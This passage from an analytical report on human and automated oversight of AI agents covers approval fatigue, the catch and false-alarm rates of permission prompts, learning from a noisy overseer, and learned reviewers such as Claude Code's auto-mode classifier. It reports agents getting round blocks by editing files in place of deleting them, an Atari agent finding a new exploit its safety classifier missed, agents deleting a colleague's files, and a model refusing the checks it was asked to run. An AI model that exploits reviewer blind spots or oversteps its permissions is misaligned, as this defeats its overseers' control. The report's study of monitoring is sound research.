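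The most important missing number is how often the testers refused safe commands. A person who refused 13.6% of all commands would score the same as these testers without noticing any danger. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's prompts. If the testers refused safe commands at that rate, they were over four times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a safe one, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. After 50 prompts, they caught 5% of dangerous commands, which is barely above the ordinary refusal rate.

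The same question applies to the classifier, since one that blocked everything would catch 100%. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that an earlier version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands by its employees, so indiscriminate blocking probably doesn't explain the 89%. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, independent software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands.

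### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the March article, and takes this as a sign that many people click through without reading. That may be true, but the approval rate is poor evidence for it. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect overseer would approve 99.9% of commands, so users might even be refusing more than they need to. The rise could mean that people became less careful or that the agent began to propose better commands.

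Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts a task, so they are willing to disagree with the agent when they have a view. The figure doesn't show what share of dangerous plans they would catch, because users can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety, and doing so is a normal way to ask for a better one. Plans are also easier to judge than shell commands. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms the user cares about, while a shell command may mean little even to a careful reader.

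The ways people avoid prompts are better evidence that they dislike answering them. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts off. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 reports of damaged or leaked files, 80 of which involved users who had let the agent act without asking. The researchers attribute this to the hundreds of prompts a session can produce. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often such users come to harm.

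*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were only slightly more careful about its actions. Among them, 61% said they often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others.

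Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how much people used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully. These results are self-reported, and developers who know more about the risks may be more honest about their habits.

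### Studies that count false alarms

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated its test, but two independent studies from 2026 measured both misses and false alarms. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, showed 80 volunteers 12 requests each from a simulated agent, half of them unsafe. In a typical unsafe request, the agent asked to send a file to an approved person, but had built the file from data the user had said not to share. Each volunteer used one of four versions of the approval screen.

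| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

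When people saw more information, they missed fewer unsafe requests, but they raised slightly more false alarms and took much longer to decide. With the last two screens, they took more than three times as long as the ten seconds per answer used in this report's earlier calculations. The small difference in unsafe approvals between these two screens could be due to chance. When the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, people using either screen approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

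The second study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its tasks. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and let through 94.1% of the necessary ones, so their false-alarm rate was about 6%. They spent about eight seconds on each action.

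Both studies found catch rates several times higher than Anthropic's. One likely reason is that unwanted requests were common, at half of all requests in Hossain and colleagues' study and 39% in Yan's. Participants also only had to judge requests, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to code at the same time. And each participant saw only 12 or 18 requests, which left little time to get used to approving them. A real overseer is more like Anthropic's testers in all these ways.

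Yan's results also suggest that showing people fewer prompts doesn't automatically make them more careful. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged, including all seven that went beyond the task. They blocked 53.9% of these seven, no more than people who judged all 18 actions.

A third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They mostly chose "ask". When the assistant asked, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action individually. Perhaps having set a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Chance may also have played a part, and Yan didn't assign everyone in this group at random.

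Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. Of the people who reviewed each action individually, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many would welcome. Only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was away. Yan counts both as overreach, so 59.6% probably understates how often people refused actions they didn't want.

Anthropic also has some evidence about real users, who do have something to lose. It had a model rate the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the classifier. Users chose their own mode and may have used each for different kinds of work, so the mode itself may not explain the difference. The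 percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how often an ordinary user approves something harmful.

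## How wrong answers raise the number of questions

An agent can learn what it needs from an overseer who sometimes answers wrongly, but it has to ask more questions. The number of extra questions depends on how often the overseer is wrong, and even more on whether the overseer would repeat a mistake if asked again.

### Random mistakes

Suppose each answer is wrong with chance p, independently of the others. After n yes/no answers, the agent has received n bits. Once it knows what the overseer wants, it also knows which answers were wrong, and describing that pattern of mistakes takes about n × H(p) bits, where

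H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is the *binary entropy* of p. That leaves 1 − H(p) bits per answer for the overseer's wishes, so telling N possibilities apart takes about log₂ N / (1 − H(p)) answers. These are the figures for the 1,048,576 sets of permissions in the 20-feature office:

| Chance of a wrong answer | Bits per answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 38 |
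| 0.27 | 0.16 | 126 |
| 0.4 | 0.03 | 690 |
| 0.5 | 0 | No number is enough |

The third row uses the rate at which InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with each other. When the error rate is close to 0.5, halving its distance from 0.5 makes the number of questions four times as large. But random mistakes only multiply the number of questions, which still grows with the logarithm of N.

Dereniowski, Tiegel and colleagues (2018) prove in *A Framework for Searching in Graphs in the Presence of Errors* that an agent can achieve this number in a broad class of searches. In each question, the agent names one candidate, and the overseer either confirms it or points to a neighbouring candidate that is closer to the right one. The candidates might be speeds, with "faster" and "slower" as answers. They might also be the 3,628,800 possible orders of a robot's ten chores, with the overseer swapping two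 consecutive chores that are the wrong way round. If at most 10% of the answers are wrong, 41 questions are enough to find the right order, even if an adversary chooses which answers are wrong.

The agent gives every candidate a weight of 1 and always asks about the weighted median. If at most 10% of answers are wrong, it divides a candidate's weight by 9 whenever an answer contradicts it. On average, each answer multiplies the total weight by at most 5/9. The right candidate loses weight only when an answer is wrong, so after n answers it still has a weight of at least 9^(−n/10), or about 0.80ⁿ. With 1,048,576 candidates, the total is at most 1,048,576 × 0.556ⁿ, which falls below 0.80ⁿ at n = 38. By then no other candidate can be left. If the errors are independent instead of capped at 10%, the agent needs some extra answers in case more than 10% are wrong.

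A cruder method is to repeat each question and follow the majority. If 10% of answers are wrong, the majority of 11 is wrong 0.03% of the time. Asking 20 questions 11 times each gives a more than 99% chance that every majority is right, but it takes 220 answers. The weighted method needs far fewer because it checks some answers less thoroughly than others.

### Noise in active learning

Noise usually removes most of an active learner's advantage over a passive one. In *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021) describe three cases, which they credit to Kääriäinen (2006).

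A learner that chooses its questions keeps its advantage if each answer is wrong with a fixed chance β below one half and the right rule is on the learner's list. For example, it can still find a speed limit by something like binary search. Hanneke and Yang prove that the number of questions grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2β)², which is 1.6 when 10% of answers are wrong and 25 when 40% are wrong.

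If the overseer is almost evenly torn about a common situation, the advantage disappears. It takes on the order of 10,000 answers to find out whether they would say yes 51% or 49% of the time, and choosing the questions cleverly doesn't help because there is only one question to ask.

The advantage can also disappear when every answer is correct but the right rule isn't among those the agent considers. Suppose a robot considers only two rules, "moving boxes is fine" and "moving boxes is not fine", while the overseer's view depends on what each box contains. If the overseer would allow 51% of moves, the robot again needs about 10,000 answers to learn which rule is better. An agent whose description of the world leaves something out has the same problem, however careful its overseer is.

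More generally, let ν be the share of cases in which the best rule on the list disagrees with the overseer's answers, and let ε be the extra error that the learner accepts. Passive learning takes on the order of dν/ε² labels, where d is the VC dimension, and no active learner can guarantee fewer than about dν²/ε². For d = 20, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, these formulas give 20,000 and 2,000 labels. Reducing ε to 0.001 makes both figures a hundred times larger. Without noise, the same reduction would raise d × ln(1/ε) only from 92 to 138.

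For years, researchers knew how to get close to the lower figure only in restricted cases. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) gives a method that improves on passive learning for every set of rules, reducing the main term in the number of questions by a factor proportional to ν. At 10% noise this is a tenfold saving, far smaller than the savings possible without noise. *Robust Interactive Learning* (2011) allows richer questions but still saves only a factor of about ν when the noise can take any form.

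Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy restore much of the saving in labels by letting the learner abstain. A random guess is wrong half the time, so they count each case the learner declines to judge as slightly less than half a mistake, such as 0.49. For a speed limit, the number of labels then grows only with the square of log(1/ε). However, their bound includes a factor of 1/p², where p is the gap between that penalty and 0.5. With a penalty of 0.49, p is 0.01 and the factor is 10,000. An agent that abstains also has to pass those cases to its overseer every time they come up, and they may be the same cases on which the overseer is torn.

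### Mistakes that repeat

Repeating a question helps only if the overseer might answer differently next time. An overseer who doesn't know that a build command reads a private key will approve it on the eleventh request too. If the overseer gives the same wrong answer every time to one question in ten, the majority of 11 answers is wrong as often as a single answer, and a 20-question search goes wrong 88% of the time.

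Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, point out two weaknesses of generalised binary search, which deletes every rule that an answer contradicts. One wrong answer permanently removes the right rule, and because the method chooses its questions predictably, a few errors in the worst places can stop it from learning anything. Their learner limits the harm by reducing a contradicted rule's weight by only about 1% and picking at random from many informative questions. Apart from constant factors, it needs at most about log N times as many questions as the best possible method, provided that the error it accepts is at least a constant multiple of the share of wrong answers.

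Asking about nearby cases works when the overseer's fixed mistakes are scattered. If the overseer is wrong about speed 0.50, the robot can ask about 0.49 and 0.51. But an overseer who underestimates how easily drinks spill will give wrong answers about a whole range of speeds. Those answers are consistent with each other, so the robot can't tell from them that anything is wrong.

### More reviewers

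If one person repeats their mistakes, the agent can ask several people and act only if none of them refuses. If each reviewer independently catches a share c of dangerous actions, n reviewers together miss (1 − c)ⁿ of them. The table shows how many reviewers it takes to catch 99%, using catch rates from the previous section. The last column assumes that false alarms are also independent. For Anthropic's testers, it uses a false alarm rate of 3%, the share of prompts that ordinary users refuse.

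| Catch rate of one reviewer | Reviewers needed | Safe actions refused by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts) | 90 | 94% |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers overall) | 32 | 62% |
| 45.0% (Hossain and colleagues' least informative screen) | 8 | 50% |
| 75.8% (their most effective screen) | 4 | 46% |

So even with full independence, a panel large enough to catch 99% of dangerous actions would also block about half or more of the safe ones.

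Real reviewers are unlikely to be independent, because what makes an action look harmless to one makes it look harmless to the others. Suppose half of the dangerous commands look odd and half look routine, and each reviewer catches 27.2% of the odd-looking ones and none of the routine-looking ones. Each reviewer still catches 13.6% of dangerous commands on average, but no number of reviewers could catch more than half.

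Anthropic's figures show that people and its automated classifier share some blind spots. Testers refused 14.6% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked (137 of 937), but only 5.2% of those it missed (6 of 116). Having a tester check each command as well would have raised the catch rate from the classifier's 89.0% to just 89.6%. Two people probably share even more blind spots than a person and a classifier do.

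Reviewers also all see the same screen. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people missed fewer than half as many unsafe requests with the most effective screen as with the least informative one, so the least informative screen probably caused more than half of the misses with it. Adding reviewers who see the same screen would prevent few of those misses. A reviewer who knows that 31 others will check the same command also has less reason to read it.

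### A rough model of fatigue

Another way to get more answers is to keep the same reviewer working longer. As an illustration, if the catch rate declined exponentially from 17% at the start of a session to 5% after 50 prompts, as it might have in Anthropic's study, the rate after n prompts would be 0.17 × e^(−0.0245n), which halves about every 28 prompts.

If a share h of the prompts is dangerous, the reviewer catches, on average, h times the sum of these catch rates. Over an endless session the sum is 0.17/0.0245, or about 7, so the reviewer catches at most about 7h dangerous actions per session on average. About 70% of those catches come in the first 50 prompts. If one prompt in a hundred is dangerous, the reviewer catches about one dangerous action every 14 long sessions. A session of 500 prompts would include about five dangerous ones, and the reviewer would miss nearly all of them.

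Low-risk questions use up attention that the reviewer needs for risky ones. Suppose a session has 200 prompts, of which two, at random points, are dangerous. The reviewer catches 0.07 of them on average. If the agent could leave out 180 harmless prompts, the same reviewer would catch 0.27, about four times as many.

The exponential curve is a guess based on two points. If the catch rate instead levelled off at 5%, a session of 500 prompts would yield about 27h catches. The model also leaves out rest. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which plans when a program should hand cases to a tiring expert, cites earlier work that used exponential curves for both fatigue and recovery. Yu and colleagues' records show some sign of a decline in real work too. Reviewers asked for changes in 11.2% of their earlier reviews and 5.6% of their later ones, although better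 code could also explain the drop.

### When asking more makes an agent less safe

Suppose an agent will carry out an action unless a reviewer refuses it, and the action has a chance q of being dangerous. If the agent asks, the reviewer catches the danger with the current catch rate c, so asking prevents q × c dangerous actions on average. But in the exponential model, one extra prompt also lowers every later catch rate by 2.4%. With N prompts still to come, a share h of them dangerous, the resulting loss is c × h × (1 − e^(−0.0245N)). The extra question therefore makes the agent less safe if

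q < h × (1 − e^(−0.0245N))

In a long session, asking about an action therefore does harm if that action is less likely to be dangerous than the average action the reviewer has yet to judge. The threshold falls to 71% of that average with 50 prompts left, and to 22% with ten left. This comparison assumes that every dangerous action would do equal harm. If the harms are unequal, q and h should be weighted by how bad the damage would be.

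In this model, asking about more actions never makes the agent less safe if all the actions are equally risky, although each extra question helps less than the one before. More questions also do no harm if the session is too short to tire anyone. In Yan's short test, people who judged every action blocked 25 percentage points more overreach than people who had written their own rules, even when Yan counted only the 94 participants assigned at random.

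The calculation is different for an agent like Zhang and colleagues', which does no harm if it never asks. The overseer may mistakenly allow a dangerous change when asked about it, so each question adds a risk of q × (1 − c). Asking makes such an agent more useful, but if the overseer is careless, it also makes the agent less safe from the first question.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 questions, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each question until it reaches 20%. A language model scores 125 coding actions for risk, and those that score high enough go to the reviewer. Sending 64% of the actions to the reviewer let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all of them let 57% through. If the reviewer never tired, sending almost everything would have been best.

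Turan says explicitly that this result follows from the assumed fatigue. The test also used far more dangerous actions than ordinary work involves, at two-thirds of the total. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports a similar simulation in which the best policy depended on the assumed rate of fatigue, and concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones matter. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which reviewing selected cases caught about 15% more than reviewing everything, with the same rate of false alarms.

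### Minimax regret with wrong answers

A single wrong answer makes the minimax-regret agent permanently discard the true rewards. If 1% of answers are wrong, this happens in 63% of interviews with 100 questions.

The agent may never notice a wrong answer. In the earlier three-option example, A was worth 8 but the overseer said it was worth less than 5. If the agent then asks whether A is worth at least 2.5, then 3.75, then 4.375, the overseer truthfully says yes each time. The answers don't contradict each other, so as the estimate moves towards 5, the only hint of a mistake is the long run of identical answers. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) concludes that the standard minimax-regret methods are unsuitable for people who give inaccurate and inconsistent answers.

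*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) reviews several ways to handle wrong answers. Toubia and colleagues (2007) keep a mixture of regions that allows for wrong answers, but the number of regions multiplies with every question. Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013) assume a limit, m, on the number of wrong answers, and the agent discards a reward function only if it contradicts more than m answers. This keeps the true reward function if m is at least the number of wrong answers, but makes each question less effective. With m = 1, one answer that A is worth less than 5 rules out nothing, and the maximum regret of choosing B stays at 5 until another answer confirms the first.

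Vayanos and colleagues object that this treats a wild mistake as being as plausible as a slight one. They limit the size of the errors instead. If the overseer's answers can be off by at most 1 in total, the answer "A is worth less than 5" implies only that A is worth less than 6, and B's maximum regret falls from 5 to 1. This limit allows for an overseer who misjudges a close call, but not for one who wasn't paying attention and gave that answer when A is really worth 8.

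Their method also accounts for these errors when choosing questions. They developed it partly for officials in Los Angeles who have to decide which homeless people get scarce housing, and who can compare two policies more easily than they can state all their priorities. Such surveys usually stop at about ten comparisons to avoid tiring people. This limit also suits the method, because the calculation grows exponentially with the number of questions when the method plans them all in advance.

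An agent can also reduce mistakes by asking easier questions. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) picks pairs of robot paths for which a wrong choice could have very bad results, and the two paths in such pairs tend to be far apart in value. In a driving task, simulated users picked the better path with an average probability of 0.96, compared with 0.92 when the program chose the most informative pairs. By the entropy formula, that would cut the number of answers needed to learn 20 bits from about 33 to 26. However, the simulated users made mistakes mainly when the options were close, while a person who approves prompts without reading them also gets easy ones wrong.

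## Ways to ask less: learned reviewers, broader questions and batching

If people answer less carefully as they get more questions, a designer has good reason to ask fewer. One way is to train a *learned reviewer*, a model that answers as the overseer would have. The designer can also replace many narrow questions with one broad question, put several questions to the overseer at once, or improve the agent's judgement of when it needs help.

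### Four and a half hours of watching Atari

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried a learned reviewer on agents that were learning three Atari games by trial and error. Atari games have no real catastrophes, so they chose events to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. A player can avert all of these at the last moment, so the overseer didn't need any skill at the game.

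The experiment had three stages:

1. The game ran slowly while one of the researchers watched every frame. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, the researcher blocked it and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty.
2. After 4.5 hours, the researchers trained an image classifier on the record of what the person had and hadn't blocked. They set its cutoff so that it would block too much rather than too little.
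3. The classifier took over from the person, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With this scheme, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them, but those agents never stopped causing them. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten, apparently because it forgot how bad the action was once it stopped trying it. The classifier therefore has to stay in place permanently. The Pong classifier also worked on other agents, blocking every catastrophe, including those attempted by an agent that had earlier been rewarded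 for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level, where points were easier to get. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the Coyote. The classifier had probably not been trained on anything like this, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the classifier. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, so a few wrong answers by the overseer had evidently caused many of the deaths.

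### The labour formula

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a reviewer as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person takes to label one observation, N is the number of catastrophes the classifier must see, and ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

The total was this small only because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Starting with an agent that well behaved, the person would have needed 110 days of continuous watching, or 1.3 working years, to collect 120 examples and teach one simple rule. The better the agent behaves, the less information about danger each of its overseer's labels provides, as with the rare hazards described earlier.

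Agents can also take a long time to reach some catastrophes. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent can die by walking off a ledge, and agents of that period might have needed 100 million frames to find all the rooms with ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a human would need a year or more to review those frames. At 0.8 seconds per frame, the review would take 11 working years. They concluded that their method, as implemented, would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to more complicated environments.

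The suggested remedies all reduce some part of the formula. An agent that deliberately looks for catastrophes early in training lowers ρ, as long as an overseer is there to block them. The overseer could also take breaks while the agent is in familiar situations, but then whatever decides when to call them back must never miss a new danger.

Later work has made better use of the labels. In *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), the agent learns a model of its surroundings and imagines several steps ahead before it acts. Four learned reviewers check the imagined states, and if a state looks dangerous, a planner picks a different action. This helps with catastrophes that can't be avoided at the last moment, such as a puck hitting a barrier because it is moving too fast to stop. In simulated control tasks, this agent had fewer catastrophes than one using Saunders and colleagues'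 scheme with the same kind of reviewers.

In some robot training, a program can replace the human supervisor almost entirely. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts with one human demonstration of the task, then uses a program in place of a person who watches throughout training and corrects the robot. If the robot's hand strays more than two centimetres from the demonstrated path, the program guides it back. If the robot gets stuck near the object, the program replays part of the demonstration. On five of six tasks, such as inserting a USB plug, the robot reached a 100% success rate at least as quickly as with a person intervening.

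People still had to label each attempt as a success or failure. More importantly, the rule works because the designers know a safe path, and staying close to it is a good enough answer to most questions. An agent that doesn't know whose files it may delete has no such path to follow.

### Reviewers for software agents

Coding agents now have automated reviewers too, though these are mostly general-purpose language models with written instructions, not models trained on one overseer's answers. In the version of Claude Code that Anthropic described in March 2026, there were three routes for an action:

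- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, went ahead without review. So did most actions that the user's own settings allowed.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also went ahead, because the user could inspect them later.
- Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, went to the reviewer.

The reviewer worked in two steps. A quick filter, instructed to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower check then reconsidered only what the filter had stopped. This reduced false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The reviewer received the user's messages and the agent's commands. It didn't receive the agent's explanations, which might have been misleadingly persuasive, or the contents of files and web pages, which might have contained planted instructions.

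When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent normally looks for another way to do the job. The program stops and turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the reviewer blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions, so false alarms should rarely take much of the user's time. But the user also never hears about dangerous actions that the reviewer allows.

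According to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions with this reviewer than with the previous default. At Gusto, a software company, the reviewer blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Some users in the article still check certain actions themselves, such as messages to other people and changes to live infrastructure. One weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be, which is roughly what the theory recommends.

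### When the user never said what was off limits

Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the PR's history.

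*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Each made the user's goal clear but left open which things the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in November with newer software. The table compares the results for Claude Code with Anthropic's.

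| Test | Unacceptable actions allowed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: real cases | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 invented data leaks | 5.7% | – |
| Ji and colleagues: all actions that changed something | 81.0% | – |
| Ji and colleagues: only actions that reached the reviewer | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Yang and colleagues: actions that reached the reviewer | 54% | 37% |

Part of the 81% comes from a gap in coverage, because more than a third of the actions were file edits inside the project, which went ahead without review. When the usual command for deleting something wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file.

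The other rows are harder to explain by coverage. In Ji and colleagues' test, the reviewer blocked about 30% of the unacceptable actions and 32% of the acceptable ones, so it wasn't telling them apart. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's because the workload is so different. That seems right, but the same difference makes the 17% weak evidence of how the reviewer handles vague requests, which are common.

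Yang and colleagues also tested the reviewers in OpenAI's Codex and in Qwen Code, which allowed 93% and 80% of the unacceptable actions. Of the 143 unacceptable actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the agent deleted a colleague's. A stronger model didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to complete any of the second-stage checks, and the program treats a refusal as a block.

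The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch, and the reviewers judged the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Unacceptable actions allowed: before | After | Acceptable actions blocked: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

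(Claude Code's first figure differs from the earlier 54% because its reviewer doesn't always give the same answer. It allowed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions.)

The agents benefited even more than the reviewers. When they repeated all 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none of the three proposed an unacceptable action. A reviewer can apply a rule far more reliably than it can guess one, so somebody still has to ask the user for the rule. Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the benchmark's answer key, which real users don't have, and didn't measure how many questions are needed to get the same information from a person.

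### Learning one user's permissions

A program might learn a user's unstated rules from their earlier decisions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues, describes a permission assistant that predicts whether a user would let an agent share a piece of personal data, such as a passport number for a flight booking. The assistant gives a language model the user's past decisions and predictions based on people who made similar choices. The researchers trained and tested it on 7,563 decisions by 181 people.

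| Past tasks for which the assistant knew the person's decisions | Accuracy | Refused requests that it would have granted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 2–8 | 82.1% | 21.2% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

The first few tasks help most, raising accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. But people granted 69% of the requests in this data, so a program that approved every request would have been slightly more accurate than the assistant with no history, even though it would have shared everything people wanted to keep private. Accuracy alone is a poor measure here, for the same reason that a high approval rate is a poor measure of an overseer.

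The assistant can also leave doubtful cases to the user. If it decides only when it is very confident, it handles 25.9% of requests and gets 94.4% of those right. Out of 100 requests, the user then answers 74 and the assistant makes one or two mistakes. If it decides everything, the user answers none and the assistant makes about 15 mistakes. The researchers kept only decisions that people had marked as "always" or "never", which are probably easier to predict than the ones people would want to think about.

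The assistant's predictions averaged 97.6% accuracy for the fifth of users it predicted best, but 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. People in the worst-predicted group tended to make more varied choices across areas of life such as travel, finance and health, so prediction may save the fewest questions for users with the most complicated wishes.

### The labels that testing requires

Even a reviewer that never consults the overseer needs labelled cases to show that it works. Suppose it catches all of m dangerous test cases. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ᵐ, or about e^(−pm). This falls to about 5% when pm reaches 3, so the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/m.

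| Dangerous cases tested, with no misses | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 52 | 5.6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A miss rate of 0.1% is a reasonable goal. If the office robot makes 1,000 decisions a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous, it faces about 37 dangerous cases a year. A reviewer that misses 17% of them lets through about six a year, while one that misses 0.1% lets one through about every 27 years.

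Showing that the reviewer is this good takes about 3,000 dangerous cases without a miss, or about 4,700 with one miss. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, finding 3,000 dangerous ones in ordinary work means labelling 30 million actions, which takes about 42 working years at ten seconds each. Labelling only the actions that the reviewer blocks would find none of its misses, because they are all among the actions it allows.

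Planting dangerous cases greatly reduces the labelling time. Labelling 3,000 planted cases takes about eight hours, plus the time needed to invent them. But the limit then applies only to the kinds of danger that somebody thought to plant. Anthropic's reviewer missed 5.7% of invented data leaks and 17% of the real cases, so a test using only the invented ones would have made its miss rate look about a third as high. Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests were also planted, and gave a far worse result.

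The limit also assumes that the agent keeps behaving as it did during the test. The Road Runner agent didn't, because it was learning what the classifier would let through. After any large change to the agent or its work, the old test cases may no longer be representative.

Finally, somebody has to label the cases correctly. When researchers plant a danger, they know the right answer. When they collect labels from everyday approvals, a careless overseer's mistakes end up in both the training data and the test. A reviewer could then match its overseer's every decision and still allow most of the dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did.

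### Asking about plans and categories

One answer to a broader question covers more actions. Yang and colleagues' added sentences are the best measured example. The three coding agents sent 360 actions to their reviewers while working on the original requests, and eight sentences, each reused for many tasks, were enough to settle whether each action was acceptable. An agent that asked "whose files may I delete, and in which environment?" at the start of a job could save its overseer dozens of later prompts.

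Users can also answer for a whole category in advance by writing rules about what to allow, but they often choose categories that are far too broad. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It says 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is nearly the same permission. A user who writes such a rule to stop prompts about harmless scripts has also approved a script that deletes the database. Claude Code ignores these very broad rules when its automated reviewer is on.

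More careful categories may not save many questions. The people in Yan's study who wrote their own rules mostly chose "ask", so the assistant still had to ask them. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, describes a program called Hedwig that instead learns guidelines from a developer's decisions and feedback and adjusts when the agent should ask. With this approach, people at least don't have to predict what they will want.

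Approving a plan is another way to answer many questions at once. For a 50-step job, one approval could replace 50 prompts, and the overseer would give it before getting tired. Claude Code's users seem to read plans, since they reject plans far more often than individual prompts. But nobody appears to have measured how many dangerous actions people catch by reading plans. A plan to "delete old experiment files" can look fine even if the agent would end up deleting a colleague's files. Unless the plan states its limits and the program checks each step against them, the approval covers actions the overseer never considered.

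### Batching

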